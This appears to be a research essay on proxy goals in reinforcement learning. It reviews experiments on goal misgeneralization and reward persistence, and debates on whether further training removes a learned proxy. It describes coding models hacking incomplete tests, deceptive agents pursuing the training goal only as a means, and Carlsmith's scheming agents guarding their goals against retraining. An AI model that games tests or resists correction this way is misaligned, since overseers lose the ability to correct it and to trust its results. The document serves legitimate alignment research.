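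If the agent enters the unexplored passage in 30 of 100 episodes and the comparison agent does so in 10 of 100, the difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 9 to 31. But the episodes come from only one agent of each kind, so the designer needs several training runs of each kind to attribute the difference to the added reward.

On some tasks, an agent trained only on the true reward never learns anything, so it cannot serve as a comparison. The designer could then start that agent closer to the goal, as in Generals.io, or use the recorded experience of the agent trained with the bonus to train a new policy without it, as Mark and colleagues did.

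### Telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill

An agent that misses the coin may be pursuing something else, or it may just be bad at the new levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) gives a practical way to tell which. It tests agents both on levels where the proxy and the true goal coincide and on levels where they diverge, and it also scores them on the proxy goal, which it never uses for training. If an agent does well where the goals coincide, but earns a low true return and a high proxy return where they diverge, it is capable and is pursuing the proxy.

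The test also needs a control for accidents, because an agent running to the right will sometimes bump into a coin it isn't pursuing. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often this happens by making the coin invisible. Agents trained with the coin always at the end missed the visible coin less often than in this baseline, so they may not have ignored it completely.

They also give a formal test of whether some goal explains the agent's path better than a fixed set of reactions with no goal. In a small grid world, the probability of having a goal was 0.9999 for a policy that reliably went to the wrong place and 0.07 for one that got stuck. The calculation needs a list of all the goals the agent might have, so it soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

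Another of their experiments, Keys and Chests, most closely resembles an added reward for partial progress. The agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* measures this tendency to over-collect keys by the average number the agent carries. Its test mazes have at most three reachable chests, so an agent that carries more than three keys is probably overvaluing them.

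These agents received no reward for collecting keys. If a designer had added a shaping reward for keys and then seen the same hoarding, they would naturally have blamed the shaping reward. Only a comparison agent trained without the shaping reward can show that the hoarding would have happened anyway.

An agent's value estimates don't reliably show which proxy it pursues. PPO trains a policy that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates future reward, and in CoinRun the two learned different proxies. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, and across 950 images they did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was present. These estimates suggested that the agent's goal was to reach the wall, but when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent walked straight through it in all 114 episodes in which it got that far.

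### Agents trained on two goals in sequence

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tested on a large scale whether an agent keeps valuing what an earlier reward reinforced. Its PPO agents saw 8 by 8 mazes as images and received a reward of 1 for reaching a coloured shape, with a penalty of 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. The shape was a cross, diamond, plus or ring, in red, blue or black. Twelve agents trained on one object each for 3 million steps. Eight copies of each agent then trained for another 3 million steps, one copy on each of the eight red and black objects, which gave 96 more agents and 108 in total.

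For the test, the researchers put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They added the color green and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair.

The agents' choices were largely consistent, even though training had never required them to choose between objects. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, and used them to predict the remaining quarter. Excluding near-ties, they predicted the favoured object correctly in 89.7% of pairs. This figure measures how well an agent's choices predict its other choices, which is easier than predicting them from its training history.

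Values from the first stage persisted. After training on a blue diamond and then a red cross, an agent still sought out blue objects and diamonds, unlike an agent trained only on the red cross. On average, two-stage agents sought out the features of their first goal more than agents whose first goal lacked those features.

When the two goals shared a feature, that feature blocked learning of the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more strongly than an agent trained only on the red cross, but it valued crosses much less. The order of training therefore mattered when the goals shared a feature, but Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order otherwise.

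The reward during training is a poor sign of whether an agent still pursues the proxy. It often dropped when the goal changed and then quickly recovered. But for some agents it didn't drop, because the new goal had a feature they were already pursuing. An agent that goes to anything red will collect the red cross from the start, so it has little incentive to learn about crosses.

Some preferences come from the network rather than the training order. An agent trained only on a red diamond mostly pursued red objects, while one trained only on a red cross mostly pursued crosses. On average, agents followed shape more than colour. Langosco and colleagues found a preference for colour in one maze experiment, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. A designer cannot assume which feature an agent will learn to pursue.

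### A model of how one goal blocks another

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a method they call latent policy gradients. It gives each feature a value, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. The agent chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(value), and reaching neither object has a value of 0. Training on a goal raises its features' values until the goal's value reaches a fixed level, 1/τ, which is about 1.4 in the fitted model.

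In the simplest case, every feature is equally noticeable and starts at 0. Whatever value the goal still lacks is then split equally between its colour and its shape:

change in each feature's value = (1/τ − current value of the goal) / 2

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
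| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.05 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

After training on a red diamond, the agent already values a red cross at 0.70 because it is red. The second stage adds only another 0.70, split equally between red and the cross shape. The cross shape therefore gains 0.35, half of what it would have gained without the earlier training. The diamond shape keeps its 0.70 because nothing in the second stage changes it. Psychologists also use the term "blocking" for a similar effect in animal conditioning.

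The full model allows some features to be more noticeable than others and lets training on one feature affect another. If u lists the feature values and φ marks the goal's features with ones, training to convergence gives

u ← u + Kφ · (1/τ − φ·u) / (φ·Kφ)

The diagonal of the matrix K measures how quickly the agent learns to value each feature. The fitted entries are 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 1.6 for black, the colour of the maze walls. With the fitted matrix and initial values of 0, the learned value of the cross ends at 0.36 if the agent trained on a red diamond first, and at 0.97 if it did not.

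For the predictions, Brown and Young added 190 agents whose mazes had also contained an unrewarded distractor object, and fitted a model with 57 parameters shared by all 298 agents. Given only an agent's training history, the model correctly predicted the favoured object in 87.7% of cases when reaching neither object counted as a possible outcome, and in 79.0% when the researchers excluded that outcome. A version given only the last goal was correct in 77.3% and 71.7% of cases, so earlier training clearly matters. A version given all the goals but not their order did almost as well as the full model, at 87.1% and 78.6%. The order can change an individual agent considerably, but it explains little of the overall variation.

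### From sequential goals to added rewards

In these experiments, the agent was rewarded only for the first goal, then only for the second. An agent trained with a bonus added to the true reward receives both at once, although annealing the bonus to zero produces a similar sequence.

A bigger difference is that the 108 agents' second-stage mazes did not contain the old goal. An agent that still valued blue diamonds never met one, so valuing them didn't reduce its reward and training didn't correct it. With a novelty bonus, the proxy usually remains available after the bonus is gone, and pursuing it takes up the agent's time. In the model, when a distractor is present, each update lowers the distractor's value, and lowers it faster the more likely the agent is to choose it.

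The experiments therefore show that a network can keep a preference through 3 million steps of training that neither reward nor punish it. They do not show that the preference would survive training in which acting on it reduced the agent's reward. They also used only one kind of network, one training algorithm and one run per training sequence. The goals were visible objects, whereas an agent may need to remember where it has been to recognise a new place.

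### Later training that rewards the opposite

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, tested the missing case with much smaller networks. Each network chose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct in 144 situations. In the first phase, rewards came from simulated human judgements, which never favoured the task in 60 of those situations. In the second phase, only completing the task earned a reward in any situation. Each network trained on each situation about 139 times in the first phase and 21 times in the second.

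Some networks learned only from the newest observation. Others also learned from stored observations (replay), in this case their entire history. Both kinds made the same number of updates. The table gives the probability that a network broke the rule during the second phase, averaged over the 60 situations.

| What the network learns | Without replay | With full replay |
|---|---|---|
| To predict which action earns the reward | Above 0.97 after 3.5 encounters per situation | 0.12 after 21 |
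| To repeat its own rewarded actions | 1.0 after 10 | Still follows the rule |

Replay preserved bad behaviour just as well. Brennan and colleagues first trained networks on the task alone for about 14 encounters. Networks that predicted the reward and used full replay still broke the rule about 10% of the time after 20,000 rounds of simulated human judgements. Without replay, the rate fell below 10% within about 30 rounds.

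This seems to contradict the maze results, where the earlier preferences survived even though PPO learns from fresh experience. The most likely explanation is that the small networks faced the same situations again with the opposite reward, while the maze agents never saw their old goal again. The systems also differ in other ways, including size and the length of the decisions, so the comparison cannot confirm this explanation.

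The replay result also needs careful reading, because a stored observation keeps its old reward and a network with replay is therefore still training on the earlier objective. Similarly, after a designer switches off a bonus, the agent continues to learn from it if stored rewards still include it. In step 4 of the test procedure, the designer therefore has to remove the bonus from stored rewards as well as new ones.

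Brennan and colleagues also show why an agent's most common choice is a poor measure of change. Suppose a learner counts how often each action has earned a reward, starting with one imaginary observation of each. After 100 encounters that rewarded the rule, it needs 100 opposite encounters before it breaks the rule half the time. But an evaluator who checks one decision per encounter will more likely than not see a violation within the first 12 opposite encounters. The test should therefore record every proxy choice, including rare ones.

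### When the payment stops

In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) tested what an agent does after a reward is removed completely. Their agent moved around 5 by 5 grids with three obstacles and a green square. A simulated caregiver gave it a reward of 0.4 for reaching the square, and each forward move carried a penalty of 0.045. After 6,000 episodes, they removed the caregiver. The agent soon stopped going to the square, and its performance dropped to zero. The results are averages over ten runs.

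The remaining reward explains the drop. Reaching a square three moves away had given a net reward of 0.4 − 0.135 = 0.265, but after the caregiver left it gave −0.135, while turning on the spot carried no penalty. Continued training therefore penalised the old behaviour, as the second phase did for the small networks. If training had stopped before the caregiver left, the agent would have kept going to the square, because it would not have learned that the reward for reaching it was gone.

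While the caregiver was present, a second kind of agent trained an internal network to predict the social reward. After the caregiver left, it used those predictions as its reward and kept reaching the square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed. The internal reward could also support new learning. After a first phase in grids with one obstacle, agents with the internal reward trained in grids with five, where they did better than agents whose learning had stopped. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner found no significant difference between the agents with the internal reward and agents that still received the real social reward.

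The pattern was the same when the caregiver rewarded the agent for helping, which meant moving a boulder so that a second player could reach its goal. After the caregiver left, the agent kept helping only if it had the internal reward.

A learned reward model in the training code is still rewarding the behaviour, even though the agent appears to value the goal for its own sake. A designer who finds a persistent proxy should therefore check for such models before concluding that the policy itself resists change.

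An inaccurate internal reward can also create a new proxy. When the researchers trained the internal reward on a twelfth of the data, the agent learned to move in loops that earned internal reward without reaching the square. Its internal reward went up while it reached fewer goals. Plotting only the reward the agent receives would have hidden the failure.

### Knowledge of the proxy after the behaviour has gone

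Changing the reward can stop a behaviour quickly without removing what the model learned from it. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, studied this in language models that write programs. An incomplete set of tests provided the training reward, and a model could pass many of them without solving the problem. A complete set, not used for training at first, measured true success. The researchers counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete tests and less than 0.1 on the complete ones.

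They use the name PRIME, after the paper's title, for three abilities. A model with PRIME can judge whether a program solves the problem, predict whether the incomplete tests will accept it, and explain how to exploit the difference. To measure these abilities, they showed the model a fixed set of hacks and asked it about each one. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of hacks for which the model scored at least 4 on all three abilities.

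In the main experiment, with the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, the score passed 0.35 at about step 124. Sustained hacking, defined as a rate of at least 0.25, began about 40 steps later. At step 180, with a hack rate of 0.40 and a PRIME score of 0.74, the researchers copied the model and changed the reward:

- With the true reward, the hack rate fell to 0.06 within 20 steps and then to 0.03, but the PRIME score stayed near 0.73.
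- With a random reward, the hack rate was between 0.04 and 0.07, and the PRIME score fell to about 0.15.
- After 80 steps of the true reward, a return to the incomplete tests brought the hack rate back to 0.25 in 22 steps. The original model had needed 164.

The high PRIME score does not show that the model still tended to hack. A model can keep the ability to hack without using it, and the true reward does not penalise that ability. The ability still matters for safety, because the model can use it again if the reward changes.

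The retrained model's fast return to hacking suggests that it still pursues the proxy, but the comparison with the original model exaggerates how fast that return was. The original model began with hardly any experience of the task, while the retrained model was still hacking in 3% of its attempts. At that rate, a group of 16 answers contains at least one hack 39% of the time, which training can then reinforce. A fairer comparison would count the original model's training steps from when it first reached a 3% hacking rate, or would use a model that had trained only on the true reward for the same number of steps.

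The effect of the random reward is also hard to interpret, because the reward may have erased the specific knowledge or damaged the model's ability to answer questions about programs in general.

Beigi and colleagues also looked for PRIME in the network's internal activations. Removing the associated patterns lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on coding problems fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. This is good evidence that the ability contributes to hacking. However, the finding that PRIME outlasts the behaviour is based on the model's answers, and the experiments cover only programming with known loopholes.

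These results suggest an addition to step 4 of the test procedure. Once the proxy behaviour has disappeared, the designer can restore the added reward for a separate copy of the agent and measure how quickly the behaviour returns. A comparison agent with the same amount of training on the true reward should take the same test.

### What each outcome would justify

| Outcome | What the designer can conclude |
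|---|---|
| The agent fails at the true goal and the proxy in the new situations | It lacks the skill, and the test says nothing about its goal |
| It chooses the true goal as often as the comparison agents do | The added reward has left no visible preference in the situations tested |
| It chooses the proxy, and so do the comparison agents | The task or the network favours the proxy, and the added reward may not be responsible |
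| It chooses the proxy more often than the comparison agents, but stops after further training | The added reward probably left a preference that experience can correct |
| It still chooses the proxy after further training that never offered the proxy | The preference has persisted, but nothing has tested how well it resists correction |
| It still chooses the proxy after long training in which doing so cost true reward | Stored bonuses or a learned reward model may still be paying for it. If not, the preference resists the training used so far |
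| The behaviour disappears but returns faster than it appears in the comparison agents | The agent has kept something useful for pursuing the proxy, such as a skill or knowledge of a loophole |

If the agent still pursues the proxy after training in which the true goal earns more reward, the designer should also check whether it ever tries the goal in the test situations. An agent that always takes the unexplored passage never experiences the goal's higher reward. A few episodes that start right beside the goal would give it that experience. If it then switches to the goal, it had kept pursuing the proxy because it explored too little rather than because its preference was fixed.

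If an agent never chooses the proxy in 300 independent test episodes, the true rate is probably below 1%, but showing that it is much lower would take more episodes. At a rate just under 1%, an agent that runs 10,000 similar episodes a day would choose the proxy almost 100 times a day.

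## Will further training remove a learned proxy?

If an agent keeps pursuing a proxy after the added reward is gone, the designer can continue training it on the true reward alone. Researchers disagree about whether this would eventually remove the proxy. Some argue that enough varied training removes any habit that reduces the true reward an agent earns. Others argue that the habit can keep the agent away from the experience that would correct it, or that an agent that understands its training could protect what it values. Most of these arguments come from essays about AI systems far more capable than the maze agents and rest more on reasoning than experiments.

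### Why varied training should remove it

*In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* argues that further training will remove a learned proxy if the environments are varied enough. The essay defends the idea of a wrapper-mind, an agent whose every decision serves one fixed goal, against critics such as nostalgebraist (2022), in *wrapper-minds are the enemy*. Each training update corrects the agent and, on average, leaves less to correct. Only pursuing the true goal works in every environment. A proxy can survive in a narrow environment, where it leads to the same actions as the true goal, but in a varied enough set the agent will eventually meet an environment where the two conflict. Following the proxy there reduces reward, so training weakens it.

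The second step of the argument is that in some environments the agent has barely enough time or resources to succeed, so spending any of them on another goal means failure. In the two-passage maze, a detour through nine squares of the long passage and back reduces the goal's discounted value by about 17%. If the designer cut the limit from 30 moves to 12, an agent that took the same detour would run out of moves before reaching the goal and get none of that value. A designer who wants to remove a taste for novelty can therefore increase the pressure against it by shortening the episodes.

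The essay predicts only the direction in which training moves an agent. Its author expects the route to depend on the order of training, and accepts that an agent may stop partway or end up with a close proxy of the goal. In the comments, the author explained that "the goal" means whatever the rewards most naturally suggest, such as winning a race, and not the reward signal itself.

### Goals that earn the same reward

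A critic in the comments objected that an agent with a slightly different goal can earn just as much reward, which leaves training nothing to correct. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) defines the training-compatible goal set as the goals consistent with the training rewards, and assumes that the agent learns one of them. In CoinRun, "reach the coin" and "run to the right" both belong to this set as long as the coin is always at the right end of the level during training.

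Varied training shrinks the set, but only slowly if the proxy and the true goal rarely conflict. Suppose they have a 1 in 10,000 chance of conflicting in each episode. After 10,000 episodes, there is still a 37% chance that the agent has never encountered a conflict. Even once it has, conflicts are so rare that a small gain in each of the other episodes can outweigh the loss.

The critic also suspected that the argument was circular, because whenever a proxy survives, a defender can say that the training wasn't varied enough. The essay's author replied that a highly capable agent has to invent new strategies in unfamiliar situations, and that training will build this ability only if the strategies serve the rewarded goal. But the critic pointed out that planning is useful for almost any goal, so training can improve it in an agent that values something else. CoinRun supports the critic, since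 the agents became good at avoiding enemies and obstacles while heading for the wrong place.

The argument is not circular if experimenters fix the amount of variety in advance. They could train groups of agents with conflicts in 0.1%, 1% and 10% of episodes, then test them on a kind of conflict that none saw in training. If more variety drives proxy choices toward zero on the new kind too, the convergence argument holds for those agents. If the agents improve only on the kinds of conflict they trained on, they have learned exceptions and kept the proxy.

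### Habits that decide what the agent experiences

An agent that always behaves the same way never receives the rewards that other behavior would earn. The critic's first example was CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Early in training, the boat happens to circle in a lagoon, where it scores points. The points make circling more likely, so the boat rarely reaches the finish line and receives the reward for finishing. In the second example, a designer rewards a strong chess program for sending its king out unprotected in front of enemy pawns. The program has already learned to keep its king safe, so it never receives the new reward and never changes. The third example is a hypothetical language model that retrieves its own earlier outputs during training, so a passage it happens to repeat early becomes more common with every round.

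The boat is a weaker example of a persistent learned proxy than it looks. The game rewarded the agent for hitting targets, not for winning, so the behavior persisted because the objective itself rewarded it.

The two therefore considered a version that rewards only winning. If the boat always circles before it races, a win also strengthens the circling. But circling less leads to earlier wins and therefore more reward, so the essayist expected the circling to shrink until it disappeared. The critic accepted this in theory but replied that real training never runs to convergence, and that a habit stays in the network's weights until something overwrites it.

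A calculation shows how both can be right. Suppose going straight to the finish is worth 1, and circling for 20 steps first is worth 0.82 after discounting. Let p be the probability of going straight. Under the simplest policy-gradient rule, the one in the partial-credit example, p grows at the rate

dp/dt = 0.36 · p²(1 − p)²

An agent that starts at p = 0.01 takes about 300 units of training time to reach p = 0.5. An agent that starts at p = 0.0001 takes about 27,800, over 90 times as long. An agent that starts at p = 0 never changes. The rule assumes exact averages, whereas a real algorithm learns from samples. With 32 episodes per update, the second agent would at first go straight at least once in only about one of every 300 updates.

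A habit that reduces true reward can therefore be certain to disappear in theory and still outlast any practical training run. The size of the loss matters less than how rare the alternative is. Halving the reward lost by circling doubles the time the habit takes to disappear, while making the direct route ten times rarer multiplies that time by about ten.

A designer can test whether missing experience is the cause by again starting some episodes close to the goal, in this case beyond the lagoon. If the agent drops the habit while a copy trained for equally long without those starts keeps it, the copy lacked experience of the alternative. Brennan and colleagues' results with small networks trained without replay suggest that experiencing the habit's downside can be enough to end it.

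### Reward as a cause of habits

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) questions whether an agent trained on a reward comes to pursue that reward at all. In one example, a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a bin. The robot is dealing with trash when the reward arrives, so training strengthens its tendencies to notice trash, pick it up and put it away. The robot may later learn that the button causes these changes, but nothing has trained it to press the button. It even has a reason not to, since pressing the button could train it to stop clearing up trash.

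Convergence theorems seem to contradict this, but a real agent cannot try everything, because some actions would destroy it. A reward it has never received also does not affect its learning as it would in value iteration, which keeps a table of how good each state is and repeatedly passes value back from each state to its neighbours. In value iteration, a large enough reward anywhere eventually affects the whole table, so the agent heads for it from any distance. Turner's example is a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world.

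Turner also answers the argument that training selects for agents that earn a lot of reward. If the goal is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for agents that reach red objects. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but most people do not treat that as their purpose.

In September 2023 Turner added a note that the essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, including PPO and REINFORCE. Turner's argument applies less clearly to an agent that searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward, because such an agent already uses reward to make its decisions. Turner suspects that the main lessons carry over to other methods, but expects the method to affect which values an agent learns.

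The variety of training tasks might matter too. Turner concedes that if an agent learns to solve mazes and write sonnets, each task strengthens the skills it requires, while both could strengthen a tendency to think about reward. But varied training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the tasks.

Turner's account explains why an agent does not stop seeking novelty as soon as its novelty bonus is switched off. The bonus no longer strengthens the habit, but the habit is still in the network. It need not be permanent, because policy-gradient training also lowers the probability of actions that turn out worse than average. It is still disputed whether the agent ends up valuing the reward itself or the activities that led to it.

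Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. To test whether the robot is one, we could let it choose between pressing the button in a dirty room and clearing the room with the button disconnected. The robot would need to have already learned what both options do, and it could not be trained further during the test.

### An old goal with a new means

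Training can also change what an agent does without replacing what it values, a possibility Evan Hubinger raised in *Sticky goals* (2022). Suppose an agent has learned some proxy goals and then learns enough about its training to see what would earn more reward. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights, could then make the agent drop the proxies and value the training goal for its own sake. It could also produce an agent that keeps the proxies as long-term goals and pursues the training goal as a means to them. Hubinger calls the agent deceptive in the second case and considers it unclear which outcome is more likely.

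Hubinger expects complicated training goals to favour the deceptive agent, because storing a reference to a more complicated goal takes a bigger change to the network, while turning a proxy into a long-term goal takes about the same change whatever the training goal is. Robert Kirk, a doctoral student at University College London, objected that the deceptive agent also has to work out what training rewards, so an honest agent could use the same calculation. Kirk later agreed with Hubinger, but only for training that favours simple networks and in which the order of experience matters little. His objection still applies to Hubinger's experiment, which concerns training in which the order matters a great deal.

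The experiment takes place in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build with them:

1. Train an agent to build houses out of diamond in one particular area.
2. Lock the agent out of that area and reward it for collecting diamonds.
3. Stop the rewards, let the agent do whatever it likes, and see whether it builds houses. Then repeat steps 2 and 3.

The agent should return to building if it learned to value diamonds as building material, but not if diamonds replaced houses as its goal. Hubinger also suggested a version in which a language model first learns to imitate users of the forum 4chan, then learns to write comments that pass for those of a politics forum. The test is whether the final model sometimes goes back to imitating 4chan where the original model would not.

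One commenter was willing to bet 10 to 1 against stickiness, predicting that the agent would leave the houses unbuilt more than 90% of the time, but first wanted to know how long the second stage would last and how the experimenters would keep the agent from building. Replies noted that an agent that built nothing might have forgotten how, so the experimenters would need separate evidence that a skill can survive the second stage. A house-building agent might also be too poor at planning to treat diamonds as a means to anything.

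If the agents built no houses, that would therefore be weak evidence against stickiness in more capable agents. If they did build houses, something would have survived, but it could be a leftover habit. A second group of agents could help show whether it was. These agents would also learn to build houses, but would then be rewarded for collecting flowers, which are useless for building them. If house-building survived only in the diamond group, its connection with diamonds probably preserved it. If it survived equally in both groups, its survival did not depend on the agents seeing the new goal as a means to the old one. Brown and Young's mazes cannot test this, because reaching the second object did not help the agent reach the first.

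### Agents that protect their goals

An agent that understands its training might try to keep its goals from changing. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines the hypothesis that it could do so by earning as much reward as possible. Training would then do little to change its goals, and the agent could pursue them later. This plan requires an agent that cares about what happens after the current episode, expects high reward to preserve its goals, and expects to have enough power later to make the effort worthwhile. The hypothesis therefore applies to much more capable systems than a maze agent that has learned to seek out new squares.

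In the strongest version, which Carlsmith calls crystallisation, the agent's goals stop changing once it aims for reward. It is already trying to earn as much reward as it can, so training can improve only its skill. This assumes that goals and skills are in separate parts of the network, which Carlsmith doubts. He imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks for a million years in exchange for billions of dollars to give away, while a machine keeps adjusting the altruist's brain to make good stacking more likely. Carlsmith thinks the altruist would probably come to love well-stacked bricks. If the same parts of a network support both its skills and its goals, improving its skills will also change its goals.

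Katja Grace, an AI researcher, pointed out another difficulty to Carlsmith. An agent that plans to make paperclips after training and one that plans to make staples would both earn as much reward as they could, so nothing in the reward would stop training from turning the first into the second. Carlsmith guesses that an agent that foresaw this would not bother with the plan. The plan also takes effort, because the agent has to think about its training and watch for a chance to act. An agent that valued the rewarded task itself could save that effort and perform slightly better.

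The best reply is that the goals only have to survive well enough. If training turns a paperclip maker into a maker of blue paperclips, it still makes paperclips. Resisting may also be worse than cooperating, because if the altruist could not leave the desert, a failed escape might lead to larger changes than stacking the bricks would. Carlsmith is unsure how large the changes would be in practice, which seems right, because they depend on how a particular network stores its goals.

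An agent could also protect its goals by avoiding certain experiences. Byrnes, in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), compares this to staying away from cigarettes to avoid addiction. Avoiding these experiences would have the same effect as the boat's circling, but the agent would do it on purpose. This should be easier to detect than the first strategy, because an agent that avoids rewarding situations gets less reward than it could.

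A direct test would be to train two copies of a capable model to act against a known goal they already have, explaining the training to only one. The experimenters would then compare how the copies behave when the models believe training is over. If the informed copy has kept more of its goal despite earning the same reward, it has protected that goal. Training that copy further, after its reward has levelled off, would test Grace's objection. Crystallisation predicts that the goal will stay the same, while under Grace's argument it could drift.

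### When correction goes too far

Removing a proxy is a success only if the reward is right. Byrnes considers a future system in which one learning process builds up knowledge of the world and another adjusts the system's desires to fit its reward. The longer the second process runs, the more closely the desires match the reward, including any mistakes in it. If human approval is part of the reward, the system could end up forcing people to approve.

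The boat race shows how a learned proxy can match the designer's goal better than the reward does. Suppose the designer wants the boat to win but rewards it for hitting targets. A boat that learns early on to head along the course is pursuing a proxy for that reward. Further training would replace this habit with circling, which earns more reward but loses the race.

Stopping the second process early leaves desires that are hard to predict, because they depend on what the system learned first and perhaps even on the random seed. Byrnes considers this a smaller problem than vague concepts. A system that values "human flourishing" may apply the idea badly in situations unlike any it has seen, with no further reward to correct it. One commenter was less worried, because models such as Claude Opus already use moral intuitions from training to reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar situations.

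Early stopping also assumes that the system learns the right desire before the wrong one. Byrnes doubts that this holds for honesty. A system may learn not to get caught misleading people before it learns not to mislead them, because people visibly react when they catch it. The desire would then be wrong from the first update, and stopping sooner would not help.

Byrnes is more hopeful about allowing only some updates, but does not offer a complete plan. In Byrnes's account, people learn compassion from others who are physically present. They still feel it for people who are absent, but those occasions do not retrain it. A designer could similarly try updating an agent only on episodes where someone has checked that the reward was deserved.

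The designer can decide whether to continue training by tracking how often the agent chooses the proxy and how well it does on an independent measure of success, such as a person's judgement of whether the boat raced well. If proxy choices fall while success rises, further training is helping. If both fall, it may be better to keep an earlier copy of the agent, even though that copy still pursues the proxy.
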